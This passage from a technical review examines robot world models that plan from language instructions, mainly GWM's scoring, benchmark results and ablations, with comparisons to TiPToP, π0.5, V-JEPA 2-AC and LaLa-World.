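3. P turns the result into the latents of the clip that the camera would record, including what happens to the objects.
4. B condenses the prediction into a vector, and the planner compares it with the vector for the instruction.

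The training loss compares the prediction with the encoded real clip:

loss = ‖P(E(o_t, drawings of the arm)) − E(real clip)‖²

This needs only video and the robot's movements, without instructions, and the recordings can include failures. The connection to language comes entirely from the embedding model's earlier training on videos with text.

The planner scores each candidate by the cosine similarity between the vectors for its predicted clip and the instruction, and higher scores are better. The gaps between candidates can be small. In the main simulated scene, the correct object's average score was between 0.007 and 0.105 above the runner-up's. The planner uses the scores only to rank candidates and has no threshold for deciding when a task is complete.

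### WISER: new words for familiar movements

Li and colleagues built a simulated test, WISER, to find out whether a robot can apply general knowledge to instructions that require no new movements. Each scene has four cubes and three printed pictures. A typical instruction is to pick up the purple cube and place it on the result of 4 times 7, which requires finding the picture of the number 28. There are 24 categories of knowledge, including animals, logos and landmarks, each with 12 training tasks and 12 test tasks. The 288 test tasks use new pictures, cube colours and descriptions, but the same 12 movements as the training tasks.

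GWM planned by retrieving 12 movements from the training demonstrations and scoring them again every second. It completed 92% of the training tasks and 87% of the test tasks. Ten VLAs fine-tuned on the same 1,728 demonstrations averaged 90% on the training tasks and 22% on the test tasks, where the best reached 47%. The VLAs typically made a competent movement, but with the wrong cube or to the wrong picture.

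GWM had the advantage of only having to choose among 12 complete movements, one of which was right, while a VLA had to produce the movement itself. Its 87% result also depended on splitting each instruction into picking and placing, with the gripper's contact sensor triggering the switch. Given the whole instruction, GWM reached 73%. Splitting the instruction lowered the best VLA's result from 47% to 30%, so 73% against 47% is the more even comparison.

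The size of the pretrained model probably contributed too. When a two-billion-parameter version of the embedding model scored true recordings of the 12 outcomes, the success rate was only 33%, below that of the best VLA. That VLA was itself built on a two-billion-parameter vision-language model, which could identify the right picture in 81% of the test scenes before robot training. After robot training, the VLA reached the right picture in 51%. The two tests differ, but they suggest that the VLA failed to use some of its base model's knowledge.

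### What makes the score work

Li and colleagues changed one part of GWM at a time:

| What the planner scored (success on WISER, %) | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GWM's predicted clip | 92 | 87 |
| True clip of each outcome | 90 | 93 |
| Prediction from numeric actions instead of drawings | 74 | 24 |
| Prediction of the final vector only, without the grid | 92 | 61 |
| Generated video, encoded afterwards | 15 | 17 |
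| Camera image and drawings, with no prediction | 8 | 9 |

Picking one of the 12 movements at random would succeed about 8% of the time, so the drawings of the arm alone are no better than guessing. The score depends on what happens to the cube, and only the prediction shows that. The generated videos looked plausible but didn't follow the commanded movements, so the planner could hardly distinguish one movement from another.

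How the action was described mattered as much as the language. With numeric actions, GWM lost most of its ability to handle new scenes, much like the VLAs. Drawings place the arm in the same image space as the objects, so the encoder can process both the same way. They also let GWM score the movements of a different arm, the xArm6, without retraining, with 83% success on the test tasks. But the drawings require a model of the robot's joints and a calibrated camera, as does most classical visual servoing.

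The choice of embedding space mattered even more. The true clips led to 93% success with the eight-billion-parameter model, 88% with a similar model from another developer, and 0% with Perception Encoder, which resembles CLIP. Because 0% is worse than random choice, Perception Encoder's scores must have consistently favoured wrong movements. Barbeau and colleagues had also found general image-text similarity to be a poor guide for planning. Besides placing pictures and text in a shared space, the model therefore has to distinguish videos of a robot doing slightly different things in the same scene.

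### Letting the search find the movement

On WISER, GWM only had to choose among demonstrated movements. To test the cost function in a less restricted search, Li and colleagues trained a new GWM on about 75,000 recordings from DROID and 35,000 from a simulator, again without language labels. They then used CEM to search for actions without any demonstrations to choose from.

In the easier of two simulated tests, the robot had to point at one of four photographs, and all four searches ended at the right one. In the other, three cubes stood around a narrow closed gripper, and the instruction named the colour of the cube to push. Each candidate was a straight slide at a fixed height, so CEM had to find only the two coordinates of the end point. It sampled 30 candidates in each of five rounds.

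In 153 of 300 searches, the slide chosen using GWM's cost moved the named cube by at least 3 centimetres. No other cube moved in any of the 300. This was a lenient test of control, since a push in any direction counted and the search didn't include height, grasping or a curved path.

A search over complete arm movements would also take much longer. GWM took about 2.5 seconds to score 16 candidates on the real robot. At that rate, scoring the 150 candidates in one pushing search would take about 23 seconds, and scoring the 8,000 that V-JEPA 2-AC considers for each action would take about 21 minutes.

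### Choosing among feasible grasps

For complete pick-and-place tasks, other components narrow the options before GWM scores them. A depth camera measures the scene, and a program groups the points above the table into separate objects without naming them. A grasp network proposes 16 grasps spread over these objects, and a motion planner turns each into a path that avoids collisions. GWM scores the 16 paths against the instruction. The system averages the scores for each object, picks the object with the best average, and uses the grasp that the grasp network rates most reliable.

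The instruction therefore has less influence than one might expect from the 16 candidates. It determines which object the robot picks up or where the robot puts it, while the other components determine how. The same system could have trouble with "pick up the cup by the handle", because the grasp network's choice of grasp would override the instruction.

Li and colleagues tested this system in one simulated scene with 14 instructions, such as "pick up the puzzle toy", and ran five trials of each. One competitor was TiPToP, which uses a large vision-language model from Google to identify objects and then plans the movement with conventional methods.

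| System | Form of the goal | Successes in 70 trials |
|---|---|---|
| GWM | Sentence | 70 |
| GWM, camera on the opposite side | Sentence | 65 |
| TiPToP | Sentence | 66 |
| π0.5, with a lenient rule for picking up | Sentence | 37 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Goal image | 25 |

For each instruction, GWM succeeded in all five trials or failed in all five, so its 70 trials amount to little more than 14 separate decisions. The researchers also chose the better camera after trying both. In the other camera's view, the gripper's shadow fell on the banana, and GWM failed every time on "the yellow object". Averaging the scores from both cameras fixed this.

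π0.5 usually reached for the right object but dropped it. The lenient rule counted any lift of more than 1 centimetre, and under the ordinary rule π0.5 succeeded only 7 times. Its low score is therefore mainly a result about grasping.

V-JEPA 2-AC's result is weak evidence about goal images in general. The model received one image per task, showing the end of a successful movement, and had to choose among the same 16 candidates. It succeeded whenever the target was the bowl or the green bin and failed otherwise. A planner that ignored the goal image and always chose the bowl and the green bin would get the same result. Random choice among three objects and two bins would succeed about 27 times in 70. One likely cause of V-JEPA 2-AC's result is that the model had to predict whole movements, feeding many of its own predictions back in as input, whereas Assran and colleagues had planned one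 action at a time with several subgoal images.

GWM also worked on a real Franka arm with new objects and an unfamiliar camera position. Over 60 trials, half of them picks and half placements, it succeeded 55 times and TiPToP 52 times. The instructions included "place it in the container made of paper" and "pick up the tool used to clean shoes". GWM chose the wrong target twice, while TiPToP never did. Five of TiPToP's eight failures came from one instruction, where it couldn't find a way to put an object into an open box. GWM ran entirely on one consumer graphics card, while TiPToP waited a median of 6 seconds for a remote model.

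These results are good evidence that GWM can connect indirect descriptions with objects in a real scene. They are weaker evidence that this requires planning with a world model, because TiPToP did about as well by identifying the object first. A world model should help more when the outcome of a movement is hard to foresee, as in pushing, but GWM was least reliable there.

The candidates also limit the robot's skills. GWM needs no new training for a new kind of task, but another component has to propose suitable movements. In a test with three cabinets, the researchers supplied trajectories for pulling each drawer and for grasping three other objects, and GWM chose the right drawer for five of six instructions. The robot could not have opened a drawer if none of the supplied trajectories did so.

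### Actions in words, goals in pictures

*LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) uses language to describe actions to a world model rather than to tell it what the user wants. Different robots and simulators represent actions with numbers in incompatible ways, so [2, 4] might be a movement in one and include a force in another. LaLa-World converts these numbers into phrases such as "move 2 left and 4 up". Its predictor is a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which reads the phrase along with the image latents and predicts the next latent.

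This allowed Song and colleagues to train one predictor on seven control datasets, together with captioned videos and pairs of images with editing instructions. On five simulated tasks, it averaged 72.1% success, compared with 64.6% for the best of the models trained separately for each domain. It was slightly worse than two of those models on real recordings from DROID. In another comparison, adding the videos and image pairs raised the average only from 59.3 to 61.6, but made the model much less sensitive to wording. Rephrasing the actions then lowered the score by 0.6 points instead of 6.8.

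CEM samples numeric actions and converts them into phrases, and LaLa-World predicts their effects. The planner still scores those predictions by their squared distance to an encoded goal image, so the user has to supply a picture of the result. Predicting what "move slightly left" will do does not establish whether the outcome satisfies "put the cup on the plate".

LaLa-Policy, which Song and colleagues fine-tuned to output actions directly, is the only version that takes task instructions. It reached 97.7% on LIBERO, compared with 95.7% when they fine-tuned the original language model instead, so the world-model training helped a little. But LaLa-Policy doesn't search over imagined futures. The image-editing data already trains the predictor to turn an image and a described change into the latent of the changed image. A planner could use that latent as its goal, much as LAGO does, if the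 prediction is accurate enough for changes that take a robot many steps.
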